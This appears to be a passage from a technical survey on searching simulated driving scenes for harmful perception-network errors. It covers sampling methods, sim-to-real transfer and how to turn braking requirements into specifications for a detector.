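Video generators depend less on which scenes were recorded. *GenieDrive* (2025) turns scenes from the CARLA simulator into realistic video, so the simulator still determines where everything is. *HelloWorld* (2026), a generator with 2 billion parameters, accepts explicit trajectories and scene conditions and is designed for repeated use inside a simulation. The paper argues that better-looking pictures alone don't make such a model practical, because users also need to change the scene deliberately.

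For testing a detector, it matters most that the generated image matches the analyst's specification. If the analyst specifies a car at 40 metres and the image shows one at 70, or none, the label taken from the specification is wrong and a correct detector output counts as a miss. A car that changes shape from frame to frame may also cause misses that no real car would. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) scores generated scenes on measures including consistency of object identity over time, physical plausibility and 3D object detection.

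Detection scores are a sensible measure of a generator, but they become circular when the detector is itself under test. If the detector fails to find the requested car, either the generator or the detector may be at fault. Measuring the car's position by other means, such as a second detector or a person, helps show which. The problem hardly arises with a conventional simulator, which draws each object at the coordinates it receives.

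### Errors the space hides and errors it invents

If a property of the scene isn't an axis, the search can't vary it. In one of VerifAI's first examples, a broken-down car and traffic cones blocked the road, as in the cone study by Ghosh and colleagues, but here the simulated car had to steer around them. The search could change the positions and directions of the objects, the simulated car's speed and reaction time, and the colour of the broken-down car. The search found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the simulated car changed lanes too late and crashed. If the colour had been fixed at white, the search could not have found this failure.

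The desert-road cube has no axis for the car's colour or type, the weather or the background. Adding them all would greatly increase the number of pictures needed to sample the space as finely. A thousand points give about 10 steps along each axis in three dimensions, but only about 3 in six dimensions, where keeping 10 steps would take a million pictures. There is also no test for whether the list of axes is complete. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia et al.) says that it may be impossible to define all the variables of a self-driving car's surroundings.

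A space can also include situations that can't occur. A cube, for example, contains every combination of its coordinates, including midnight brightness with the sharp shadows of noon. A network's mistake on a picture of such a situation doesn't reveal a real problem. Seshia and colleagues warn that a very loose model of the surroundings produces so many of these mistakes that the results become useless. In an extreme case, Cheng and colleagues considered every possible pixel value, and the counterexamples were pictures without any texture, which experts rejected.

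Constraints such as Scenic's "require" remove impossible scenes, but they can easily remove unusual ones too. A good constraint excludes physically impossible scenes and keeps those that show bad driving. For example, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* reports an error involving a car slightly on the wrong side of the road, which an analyst who allowed only correctly positioned cars would have missed.

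The renderer can cause errors too. A network may miss a pasted car because, unlike a real one, it has a hard outline or no shadow. Reconstructed scenes have their own defects. *GaussFlaw* (2026) reports 80,049 marked faulty regions in 14,289 pictures from three Gaussian-splatting methods, or 5.6 per picture. Finished models probably do better, since the pictures came from six stages of training, some of them early. The pictures also came from general datasets instead of driving scenes.

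Besides wasting the analyst's time, artefacts can hide a danger by making a network look better than it is. If an outline makes the pasted car stand out from the background, the network may detect it where it would miss a real one.

### How well simulated failures carry over to real roads

*From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) divides the difference between simulation and reality into an appearance gap (textures, lighting, sensor artefacts) and a content gap (layouts and behaviour that the simulation lacks). Better rendering narrows only the appearance gap. It does not add content that nobody thought to include, such as a cow on the road. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that generative models also often perform well on data like their training data and much worse on anything different, which is a problem for a search that deliberately looks for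 unusual scenes.

Fremont and colleagues measured the combined effect with a real car. In simulation, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. They ran 1,294 variations, and in about 2% of them the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. They then chose seven cases and repeated them on the test track with a dummy on a moving platform, for a total of 23 runs:

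| In simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

The simulation was clearly useful for choosing tests, and one of the five unsafe runs was a collision. But with only eight runs, the true share of unsafe cases that carry over could easily be between a quarter and nine tenths. Individual distances were also unreliable. In one case the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away, while the real one came within 1.94 metres on its first run. Another case produced distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five attempts.

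The collision happened because the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Bad planning caused most of the other unsafe runs. The software detected obstacles with a laser scanner, not a camera, so these figures don't show how often a camera network's errors in simulation would recur. Fremont and colleagues list other possible reasons for the differences, including position errors, imprecise timing of the dummy and different computer hardware. They add that even small rendering details could change how the perception software behaves.

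Track tests are slow. This one took about eight people half a day to set up and another half day to complete around 25 runs. Kim and colleagues' 2021 paper proposes looking for the failure in existing recordings instead. Large driving datasets come with labels for each object's position, direction and type, which in effect supply the missing map from photographs to scene descriptions. The analyst describes the failure in a Scenic program, and an algorithm returns every recorded picture whose label the program could have generated. If the network also fails on those pictures, the failure wasn't just an artefact of the renderer.

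*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single pictures to recordings in which the cars move. Its algorithm was more accurate than commercial vision-language models at finding recordings that match a scenario, and orders of magnitude faster. If a search returns nothing, the developer learns that the dataset has no example of the scenario.

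The comparison only works for properties that people have labelled, and the 2021 version ignores any others that appear in the program. If the labels don't record colour, a search for an orange car behind traffic cones also returns images of white and grey cars, and a network that fails only on orange cars may seem to pass.

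## Searching the images for errors and checking which errors cause a collision

With a renderer that can draw any point of the slice between 30 and 60 metres, the analyst can look for pictures that the network gets wrong. One pass of the search has six steps:

1. Pick points in the slice.
2. Render them and run the network on each picture. Every picture contains a car, so "no car" is an error.
3. Fit a simple function to the network's answers, to predict its answers at the points in between.
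4. Pick new points, run the network on those too, and count how often the function predicted the wrong answer. If it did so too often, add more points and fit it again.
5. Start the simulated car from speeds and distances in the region that match the errors, with the real network in the loop, and check each run against the minimum-distance formula.
6. If no run violates the formula, revise the region and search again.

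An error is harmful if it leads the car to violate the requirement, and benign otherwise. Only step 5 can show which errors are harmful.

### A simple function in place of the network

Dreossi and colleagues fit the function, which they call f̃, by linear interpolation. Its input is the three coordinates of the cube instead of 1.8 million pixel values. Suppose the network outputs "car" (1) for a picture at 40 metres and "no car" (0) for one at 44 metres, with the same lateral position and brightness. Linear interpolation gives 0.75 at 41 metres and 0.25 at 43. If f̃ rounds to the nearest label, it predicts errors from about 42 metres onwards. In three dimensions, it interpolates between several nearby points instead of two.

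The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of test points on which f̃ disagrees with the network. Each round adds points to the set used to fit f̃ and draws a fresh test set. The loop ends when the share of disagreements is at most ε. Nothing guarantees that the loop will end, but Dreossi and colleagues report that in practice it always did.

The function f̃ shows the analyst where errors cluster and gives a quick way to choose candidates for the simulation. The threshold ε limits how often f̃ disagrees with the network, but it is easily mistaken for a limit on the network's own error rate. If the network misses 5% of the cars, a function that always predicts "car" disagrees with it on only 5% of the pictures. That function would pass a test with ε = 10% without locating any errors. The analyst should therefore also check how many of the known errors f̃ predicts.

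The sampling step in the published algorithm doesn't use f̃, although Dreossi and colleagues write that fitting f̃ appears to drive the sampling towards harmful errors. An analyst could get that effect by placing new points where f̃ is close to 0.5, along the edges of the clusters.

### Halton points, lattices, grids and random samples

The function can't predict an isolated error that lies between the samples, so it matters how the samples are spread. Mathematicians measure evenness by discrepancy. For m points X in the unit cube, it is

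D(X) = sup over boxes B of | #(X, B)/m − vol(B) |

where #(X, B) is the number of points in the box B and vol(B) is the box's volume. If a box takes up 15% of the cube but contains only 11% of the points, the difference for that box is 0.04. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all boxes. A low-discrepancy sequence keeps it small however many points the analyst takes.

The Halton sequence is one of the two that Dreossi and colleagues use. To get the i-th value, write i in a prime base, reverse its digits and put them after the point. In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which reverses to 011, and 0.011 in binary is 3/8. Each axis needs a different prime. With bases 2, 3 and 5, and the second axis stretched to cover 30 to 60 metres, the first six points are:

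| i | Lateral position (base 2) | Distance (base 3) | Brightness (base 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 m | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 50 m | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 33.3 m | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 43.3 m | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 53.3 m | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 36.7 m | 0.24 |

By coincidence, the first point is a picture that led to a collision in the published study.

A grid of 1,000 points has only 10 values on each axis, so in the slice it would show the car at 10 distances, about 3 metres apart. It could miss an error confined to a 2-metre band of distances, however far that error extended along the other two axes. A thousand Halton points show the car at 1,000 different distances. The analyst also has to choose a grid's spacing in advance, whereas a Halton search can stop or continue after any number of points.

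Random points leave gaps by chance. Suppose we divide the slice into 8 × 9 × 5 = 360 equal boxes. Each box contains exactly one of the first 360 Halton points, while 360 random points leave about 132 boxes empty on average. The advantage of Halton points shrinks as the number of axes grows. With eight axes, the last two use the primes 17 and 19, and the first 16 points lie on a straight line when plotted on those two axes.

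The other sequence is a lattice. Its i-th point is (i/m, {iα₁}, {iα₂}), where α₁ and α₂ are irrational numbers and {x} is the part of x after the decimal point. With m = 300, α₁ = √2 and α₂ = √3, the 58th point is (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589). Dreossi and colleagues don't give their constants, but they report exactly these coordinates for one isolated error, so they probably found it in a lattice of 300 points rather than among the 1,000 points they used for fitting.

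### AlexNet and Inception-v3 on the desert road

The first published search tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both networks are long out of date, so the results help illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current detectors.

Dreossi and colleagues sampled 1,000 lattice points from the whole cube, fitted f̃ for each network and tested it on 300 more points. The fitted f̃ made 26 wrong predictions for AlexNet (an error rate of 0.0867) and 52 for Inception-v3 (0.1733). Inception-v3 was the better detector and missed fewer cars, but its errors were presumably more scattered and so harder to interpolate.

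AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few such pictures. At a brightness of 0.2, f̃ predicted errors for lateral positions between 0.4 and 0.5, so the team ran the full simulation at that brightness with the obstacle at 0.5. The car started at 25 mph, 40 metres from the obstacle. Because the requirement was to avoid a collision, a positive robustness value is the smallest distance in metres between the car and the obstacle during the run.

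| Start | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph, 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 28 mph, 50 m | 9.93 | Benign |
| 24 mph, 35 m | 7.40 | Benign |
| 25 mph, 45 m | 7.67 | Benign |
| 27 mph, 45 m, obstacle moved to the right | 9.09 | No error, no collision |
| 31 mph, 56 m, obstacle moved to the left | 12.41 | No error, no collision |

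The last two rows are the study's best evidence that the network's errors caused the crashes. They have the same speed, distance and brightness as the second and third rows, but the obstacle is moved sideways, and f̃ predicts a correct label for the new picture. Moving the obstacle sideways doesn't make the run any easier, because the requirement uses the distance along the road.

The benign rows are harder to explain. Starting at 25 mph, the car crashed from 40 metres away but stopped 7.67 metres short of the obstacle from 45 metres away. If the network had missed the obstacle all the way to 30 metres in both runs, the radar would have taken over at the same speed and distance, and the outcomes would have been about the same. The network therefore probably recognised the obstacle at some point during the second run, but Dreossi and colleagues don't report the frame-by-frame labels, so this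 is a guess. They present these starts as examples and give no totals, so the table doesn't show what share of AlexNet's errors was harmful.

### From one wrong picture to a harmful run

As a car approaches a stationary obstacle, its pictures follow a line through the cube, because the distance falls while the lateral position and brightness stay the same. In the worked example, a car travelling at 20 m/s must detect the obstacle by 45.3 metres. If it starts at 50 metres, an error in the first picture is harmful only if the network keeps missing the obstacle along the whole stretch of the line down to 45.3 metres, or about seven frames.

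A large cluster of errors can therefore cause collisions at many speeds, while an isolated error matters only near the top of the region's speed range, where the car has only a frame or two of margin. The analyst can screen candidates by checking whether f̃ predicts errors along the whole stretch. The simulation must render a new picture for every frame, because repeating the first wrong label would make brief errors look harmful.

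When a replayed error is benign, the method requires revising the region, but neither Dreossi and colleagues nor *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* gives a rule for doing so. It is safe to remove the exact combination of start and picture just simulated. Removing its neighbours is risky, because the benign start at 25 mph and 45 metres is only 5 metres from one collision in the table and 2 mph from another.

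In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) show that a missed detection can be harmless in one situation and lead to a collision in another. In one simulated run, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. They kept the colours, vehicle models and fog setting the same and searched over the remaining variables, such as the starting positions and a pedestrian's walking speed. They found a case in which the missed detection led to a rear-end collision.

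### How many errors are benign?

Two later studies do give proportions. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) counted how many errors in each part of a simulated automated car led to a failure of the whole car. On average, 3%, 6% or 19% of perception errors did, depending on the error threshold.

Longer errors are more dangerous. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car crashed in 27.3% of simulated motorway runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from its perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. A detection error may therefore still cause a crash after the detector recovers if the controller has to start tracking the vehicle again.

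In stop-and-go traffic, the same errors caused fewer collisions, but the car came within 1 metre of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the errors. Most of these runs satisfy a formula that only rules out collisions but violate one that requires a 2-metre gap while the car is moving. The proportion of errors counted as benign therefore depends on the required distance as well as on the detector and the controller.

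### The car 4.88 metres away

The isolated error at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589) came from Inception-v3. The picture shows a car towards the left, in medium light and only 4.88 metres away. The network recognised the car in the surrounding samples but missed it in this one.

This error, the most alarming-looking in the study, made no difference to the simulated car because the radar covers this distance. The car crashed from the same starting speeds as with a perfect detector. The error is benign only in the sense that correcting it would not prevent any of those crashes.

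*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, published in 2018, shows two Inception-v3 errors from the same kind of cube. In the first, the other car is too far away to be a hazard. In the second, the other car is slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough "to potentially cause a violation". The second could well be the picture from 4.88 metres, but the 2018 paper gives no coordinates, so the two papers are not enough to confirm this.

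If they are the same, the accounts conflict for a car with radar. The 2018 paper uses a 2-metre threshold instead of zero, but the conflict remains because the controller ignores the network at this distance whatever the threshold. A difference in the car could resolve it, since the 2018 paper describes the sensor as a camera with a detector and doesn't mention radar. If the car in the worked example had no radar, it could stop 2 metres short of an obstacle 4.88 metres away from speeds of up to 3.6 m/s (8 mph), provided the network detected it at once. At those speeds, missing the obstacle would be harmful for the car without radar but irrelevant for the car with it.

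### The cow detector

For their second study, Dreossi and colleagues modified a driving simulator from Udacity. The car follows a fixed route, and a small eight-layer neural network labels camera images "cow" or "not cow". If the label is "cow", the car brakes until it stops. They trained the network on 800 road images, and it correctly labelled 95% of another 200.

They then sampled this scene's cube (sideways position, rotation and redness) with both a Halton sequence and a grid. Both samples contained a cluster of errors in the same corner of the cube, and one also contained an isolated error elsewhere. The 95% accuracy did not reveal the cluster because it is an average over images that are not concentrated in that corner.

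When Dreossi and colleagues ran the simulation with the misclassified images, most of the images led the car to hit the cow. They give no numbers, so "most" could mean 60% or 99%.

This study did not include the simulations with the two imaginary detectors. Simulating the always-wrong detector would probably have saved little work, because this car relies on its camera alone, like the car without radar in the worked example. Simulating the perfect detector would still have helped rule out starts from which the car hits the cow even if the network recognises it. A published video does show the car stopping for a cow that the network detected.

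### Searches guided by the robustness value

Halton points, grids and random samples are passive methods because the choice of each point doesn't depend on earlier results. Active methods use those results to choose where to sample next. Dreossi and colleagues built both kinds into VerifAI. Its active methods include cross-entropy sampling, which draws more points from the parts of each axis where failures have occurred, and Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next point using a statistical model fitted to the results so far. In the traffic-cone scene, active searches guided by the robustness value efficiently found failures such as the orange car that hid the cones from the network.

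An optimiser needs a number that falls as it gets closer to a failure, and the robustness value doesn't always do so. Suppose the car in the worked example starts at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle. If the network recognises the obstacle immediately, the robustness value is 4.7, whatever the brightness or lateral position, so the optimiser can't use it to rank pictures until it finds one that the network misses. After that, each missed frame at the start of the run lowers the value by 0.67, which gives the optimiser a slope to follow. The network's confidence in its label could guide the search earlier. Dreossi and colleagues suggest, as future work, finding the axis along which a change would reduce that confidence.

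In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues compared five methods of choosing scenes for a simulated car with emergency braking. They varied the road, weather, time of day and traffic, and how blurred or blocked the cameras were. The share of high-risk scenes was 56% for a grid, 66% for random sampling and 71% for Halton points. It was 83% for a random search that explores near each risky scene, and 92% for a form of Bayesian optimisation, which took longer. These shares are not collision rates, because the risk score combines an estimated hazard rate with penalties for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and leaving the route. The last two methods also had the advantage of using this score to choose scenes.

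A search can find many similar failures, such as 50 pictures of the same dark car in the same place, which amount to one fault for someone trying to fix a detector. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, looked at both the number and variety of failures. They searched seven traffic scenarios for 30 minutes each, requiring the vehicles' centres to stay at least 5 metres apart. Cross-entropy sampling found the most failures, but in a narrow part of the search space, while Halton sampling found fewer but covered the space well.

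Their own method, based on the multi-armed bandit problem, found almost as many failures as cross-entropy with more variety. It divides each axis into buckets and samples next from the bucket j with the highest value of

Q_j = μ_j + √(2 ln t / T_j)

where μ_j is the share of samples from that bucket that were failures, T_j is the number of samples from it, and t is the number of samples in total. Suppose that after 100 samples, one bucket has produced 20 failures in 40 tries and another none in 4. The first scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98 and the second 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the search returns to the neglected bucket.

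Researchers now also use language models as optimisers. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a method in which the model receives a description of the system, the inputs tried so far and their robustness values, then proposes the next input. This repeats until a run has a negative robustness value or the budget is used up.

Guiding the search is most useful when simulations are slow. Viswanadha and colleagues report that a single run can take a minute or more. Akinwande and colleagues could use dense uniform sampling instead because their simulated images are tiny.

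### Searching the images first or the whole system at once

An optimiser can also vary speed, distance and scene together in the full simulation, skipping both the region and the separate search for errors. Tuncali and colleagues do this and contrast it with the Berkeley method, which first looks for errors in still pictures. In their scenario, a car with only a camera drives between parked vehicles while a pedestrian steps into the road. The scene has 13 settings with fixed options, such as colours and fog, and three that vary continuously.

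Trying every combination of settings, with the continuous ones reduced to four values each, would take about 31 billion runs. The search instead started with a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Covering all 2,562 pairs took 47 tests. Simulated annealing then varied the continuous settings in the most promising of those tests, making random changes, keeping those that helped and occasionally accepting one that didn't. The search aimed for a robustness value near zero, which means a near miss or a very gentle collision. In 20 trials of 200 simulations each, this combination came closer to zero on average than a covering array followed by random changes, and random search alone did worst. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a similar search with 195 covering-array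 tests, followed by up to 300 further simulations for each requirement.

Because a search of the whole system doesn't rely on the two imaginary detectors, it can find a crash caused by a flickering detector from a start that the subtraction would have removed. It can also find failures in which the network makes no large error on any single image. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested steering networks both on recorded images and in a simulated car, in more than 700 scenarios. Every large error on the recorded images led to a severe safety violation in the simulated car, but many violations in the simulation involved no large error, because small steering errors added up over time. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which the two kinds of test would agree, and found none where the probability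 of agreement was above 71%. Small errors can also add up in a braking network that reports a distance, though not in one that outputs only one of two labels.

The disadvantage is that most of the effort may go into failures unrelated to the network. In the worked example, 52% of the map leads to a violation with any detector. The most negative robustness values come from high speeds and short distances, so an optimiser that can choose the start will search there first. Random sampling isn't much better. Suppose the network misses the obstacle throughout the approach in 5% of scenes. Only 7% of starts are in the region, so about 1 run in 290 shows a collision that the network could have prevented, compared with 1 in 20 if every run starts in the region.

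Wang and colleagues saw this effect in practice. They ran two existing whole-system searches for six hours each and attributed a failure to perception only if perception made an error and no other part of the software did. They attributed 9 of the 98 failures from one search to perception, and 6 of the 265 from the other. They then built a search that favours scenes with large errors in a chosen part of the software and small errors elsewhere. With perception as the target, it found 55.3 such failures over four scenarios (presumably an average of repeated runs), compared with 18.3 for the best existing method. It still runs the whole car in every test, so the improvement comes from directing the search at one component, not from searching still images.

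Dreossi and colleagues did not run a whole-system search on their Simulink car, so their study doesn't show how many simulations the region saved. The closest comparison with equal simulation budgets is in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026), which divides the problem differently. It splits a drive into short pieces, simulates each separately and combines the results to estimate how often the car meets its requirement. The average deviation from a reference estimate was 0.038 with the drive divided and 0.039 with it undivided. Dividing the drive did not make the estimate more accurate, but the same short runs could be reused for many different drives. A region of uncertainty can also be reused, because it stays valid for every new version of the network as long as the rest of the car is unchanged.

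The two approaches also combine well. An analyst can start a whole-system optimiser inside the region, so that it doesn't waste time on unavoidable crashes, and reserve some runs for starts outside it.

### Newer detectors and driving models

Recent work continues to look for ways to recognise harmful errors with less computation than simulating each one in full. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking whether a collision is physically possible, then estimating how much braking or steering would be needed to avoid it. This requires no controller, so developers can use it early. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a simpler rule that counts a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a marked region of interest in the image.

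Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the controller itself. They insert an imaginary object into the list of detected objects and check whether the controller's action changes. If S is the current list and π(S) the resulting action, the positions that matter are

Z(S) = { x : π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S) }

where oₓ is an object at position x. Their aim is to save computation while driving. A detector first processes the whole image at low resolution, then looks again at high resolution only at these positions and at the detected objects that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, this led to the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution in about 98% of frames, with about a quarter of the pixels.

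The same test could screen errors in a search. If a missed car is outside Z(S), detecting it would not have changed the controller's action in that frame. Missing a car inside Z(S) can change the action without causing a collision. In the worked example, reporting a car 40 metres ahead always triggers braking, but a vehicle travelling at 25 mph can safely wait for the radar. Z(S) therefore contains situations that the region of uncertainty leaves out.

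Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which plans the car's path directly from camera images, so they have no separate detector to test. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tests such models with pairs of scenes that are identical except for one obstacle. In CARLA simulator scenes, the planned path ran into the obstacle in 58% of cases at locations like those the model had seen before, and in 65% at new ones.

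These tests evaluated a single planned path, so the model might still have corrected the path while driving. The researchers placed a stationary vehicle in 24 reconstructions of real drives and let the model replan as it approached. Frontal collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven without a collision, 13 ended in one after the vehicle was added. Because an inserted vehicle might look artificial, the researchers also ran a stricter test using a vehicle already in the recording, which either stopped or drove on.

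## From a region to search to a requirement the detector must meet

A carmaker that buys a detector has to tell the supplier what the detector must do. The researchers who proposed deriving constraints from the braking requirement have given different answers over the years about whether those constraints specify this. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia and colleagues call them "a guidance on where to search for counterexamples", as opposed to a specification of the network. In the more ambitious 2020 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, they want the constraints to guarantee the system-level requirement and call them a "partial specification". Later in the same manuscript, they suggest using the constraints to focus the analysis of the component, which is closer to the 2018 view. By 2022 they were calling the constraints a component-level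 specification.

All three versions cite the braking work by Dreossi and colleagues, which yields only a set of inputs. A requirement that a supplier can be held to must also include a condition on the outputs.

### What the input region leaves out

A specification for a program often has the form

P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)

which means that if the input x meets the precondition P, the output y must meet the postcondition Q. A contract for a detector has the same two parts, an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output. In the worked example, the region of uncertainty supplies P, which is true of pictures that show a car 30 to 60 metres ahead. It doesn't supply Q. A detector that outputs "no car" for every one of those pictures is useless, but it doesn't contradict anything in the region.

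For a detector with two labels, Q is easy to add, because every picture in the slice contains a car:

for every point a in the slice, f(γ(a)) = "car"

If the network meets this condition, the controller brakes at the first frame, and the simulated car keeps its distance whenever it starts from a state that it could handle with a perfect detector. The 2020 description is then correct, at least for pictures that the renderer γ can draw. But sampling can't show that the condition holds at every point of the slice, so in practice the analyst still has to search for counterexamples, as the 2018 paper describes.

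The condition is also much stricter than the car needs. At 20 m/s the detector can miss the obstacle in 21 of 22 frames without harm, but a single miss breaks this contract, so an adequate detector would fail it. The harder problem is to find a Q that rules out the harmful errors and as few others as possible.

### How wrong a distance estimate can be

Suppose the detector in the worked example reports a distance instead of a label, and the controller brakes when the estimate falls to 50 metres or less. At 20 m/s, the car must have this report by the time the obstacle is D(20) = 45.3 metres away. If every estimate is too high by e metres, the true distance is 50 − e when the controller reacts. The car is therefore safe only if

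50 − e ≥ 45.3, so e ≤ 4.7 metres

The camera takes a picture every 0.67 metres, and the car may pass the trigger point just after taking one. In the worst case this reduces the allowance to 4.0 metres.

Underestimates can't violate the minimum-distance formula. If the detector reports 40 metres when the obstacle is 60 metres away, the car brakes at once and stops 16.7 metres short. A lower limit on the estimate has to come from a different formula, such as the one against needless braking.

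The 4.7 metres apply only at 20 m/s. With the trigger fixed at 50 metres, the allowance changes quickly with speed:

| Speed | Report needed by | Largest constant overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s | 31.3 m | 18.7 m |
| 18 m/s | 38.0 m | 12.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 45.3 m | 4.7 m |
| 21 m/s | 49.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 22 m/s | 53.3 m | −3.3 m |

The negative number in the last row means that the detector would have to underestimate the distance by at least 3.3 metres, which is an unreasonable requirement to give a supplier. The fault is in the controller, which waits until 50 metres to brake at a speed where the car needs 53. A better controller would brake at an estimate of D(v) + 4.7 metres, which gives the detector the same allowance at every speed up to about 22.5 m/s. Above that speed, the trigger point is more than 60 metres away, where the camera can't show the obstacle yet.

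The requirement on the detector therefore depends partly on how the engineers design the controller. For each metre they move the trigger outwards, the detector gains a metre of allowance, but the vehicle brakes earlier.

The controller doesn't release the brakes once it has applied them, so if the error varies from frame to frame, a single estimate of 50 metres or less is enough, as long as it comes while the true distance is between 60 and 45.3 metres. A detector that overestimates by 100 metres in every second frame is safe in this car if the other frames are accurate. Requiring every estimate to be at most 4.0 metres too high is sufficient, and a developer can test this on single pictures. The exact condition is weaker, but it applies to sequences of frames.

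### Weakest preconditions of the controller

The calculation above is easy because the controller has one rule. Rueß and Burton (2022) propose a general version in *Safe AI*, with emergency braking as their running example. It uses the weakest precondition, a standard idea from program verification. A program's weakest precondition for a given goal is the set of all inputs from which the program is certain to reach that goal. It is "weakest" because it excludes no input unnecessarily.

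Let S be the set of safe states and wp(controller)(S) the weakest precondition for staying in S. Rueß and Burton use this set as the postcondition for perception:

for every x in S, perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

If the car starts in a safe state and perception meets this condition at every step, the car stays safe.

In the worked example at 20 m/s, let S be the set of states in which the obstacle is at least 45.3 metres away or the controller has already ordered braking in time. If the obstacle is 46 metres away or more, the car will still be in S at the next frame, so any estimate is acceptable. If the obstacle is between 45.3 and 46 metres away and the car isn't braking yet, the estimate must be 50 metres or less. The requirement therefore constrains only the last frame before the deadline, and only if no earlier estimate has triggered the brakes. This is the exact condition on sequences,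 written so that a program can check it one step at a time.

As printed, the formula makes wp(controller)(S) a single set of acceptable outputs for all states, but which outputs are acceptable depends on the state. An estimate of 52 metres is harmless when the obstacle is 55 metres away but causes a violation when it is 45.5 metres away. Taken literally, the formula would allow only estimates that are safe in every state, so the detector would always have to report an obstacle within 50 metres. The analyst has to compute a separate set for each true state instead.

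Another slip matters to anyone who updates a controller. Rueß and Burton write that the separate analyses of perception and control still fit together after an update as long as

wp(controller′)(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S)

where controller′ is the new version. The inclusion should run the other way, because the new controller must accept every output that the old one accepted. Suppose an update moves the trigger from 50 to 48 metres. The allowance for a constant overestimate falls from 4.7 to 2.7 metres, so the set of acceptable outputs shrinks, as the printed condition demands. A detector that reads 4 metres too high was safe before the update and isn't afterwards.

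Rueß and Burton warn that their exposition may seem "rather sketchy and speculative", and they want to see these ideas "stress-tested on challenging real-world AI systems". For a controller with many modes and a car with gears, computing the set requires simplified models of both. Rueß and Burton suggest using the set in training as well, by adding a penalty that is zero exactly when the output meets the condition.

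### Assumptions generated by a program

A program can do this calculation if the controller and the vehicle have a finite number of states. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did it for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from a picture of the taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

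They divided position and heading into three ranges each, which gives nine possible estimates. They then modelled the controller and the aircraft as states with transitions between them, and let the network output any estimate. An algorithm removes every sequence of estimates that can lead to a violation. The remaining sequences are the weakest assumption, meaning the system is safe with a given network if and only if the network's outputs stay within them.

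A second algorithm extracts rules for single pictures from a version of the assumption that also refers to the aircraft's true position. If the aircraft is in the right-hand third of the taxiway and pointing right, it has to turn left immediately. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates, so those three are acceptable, although two of them are wrong. If the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight ahead, all nine are acceptable, because no single mistake can take it off the taxiway. This case resembles a start outside the region of uncertainty, except that the rules cover one step at a time.

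Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a network that follows every single-picture rule also meets the assumption about sequences. The converse isn't true, just as a car can be safe with a detector that is sometimes more than 4.7 metres off. Single-picture rules are stricter, but a developer can test them on any labelled picture without a whole run.

The method still works with finer divisions. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states, and the program found an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds. The assumption for nine estimates has only seven states, so a person can read it.

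The full safety argument has two premises. The first is that the controller and aircraft are safe with any network that meets the assumption, which follows from how the program builds the assumption. The second is that the camera and network always meet it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider the second premise infeasible to prove, because nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely and the network is too complex.

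They propose using the assumption as a monitor instead, which checks the estimates during operation and raises an alarm when a sequence leaves the permitted set. To estimate how often alarms would occur, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and put them into a probabilistic model. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe, but each alarm interrupts the journey, and the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This probability rises much more slowly for the more accurate of two networks.

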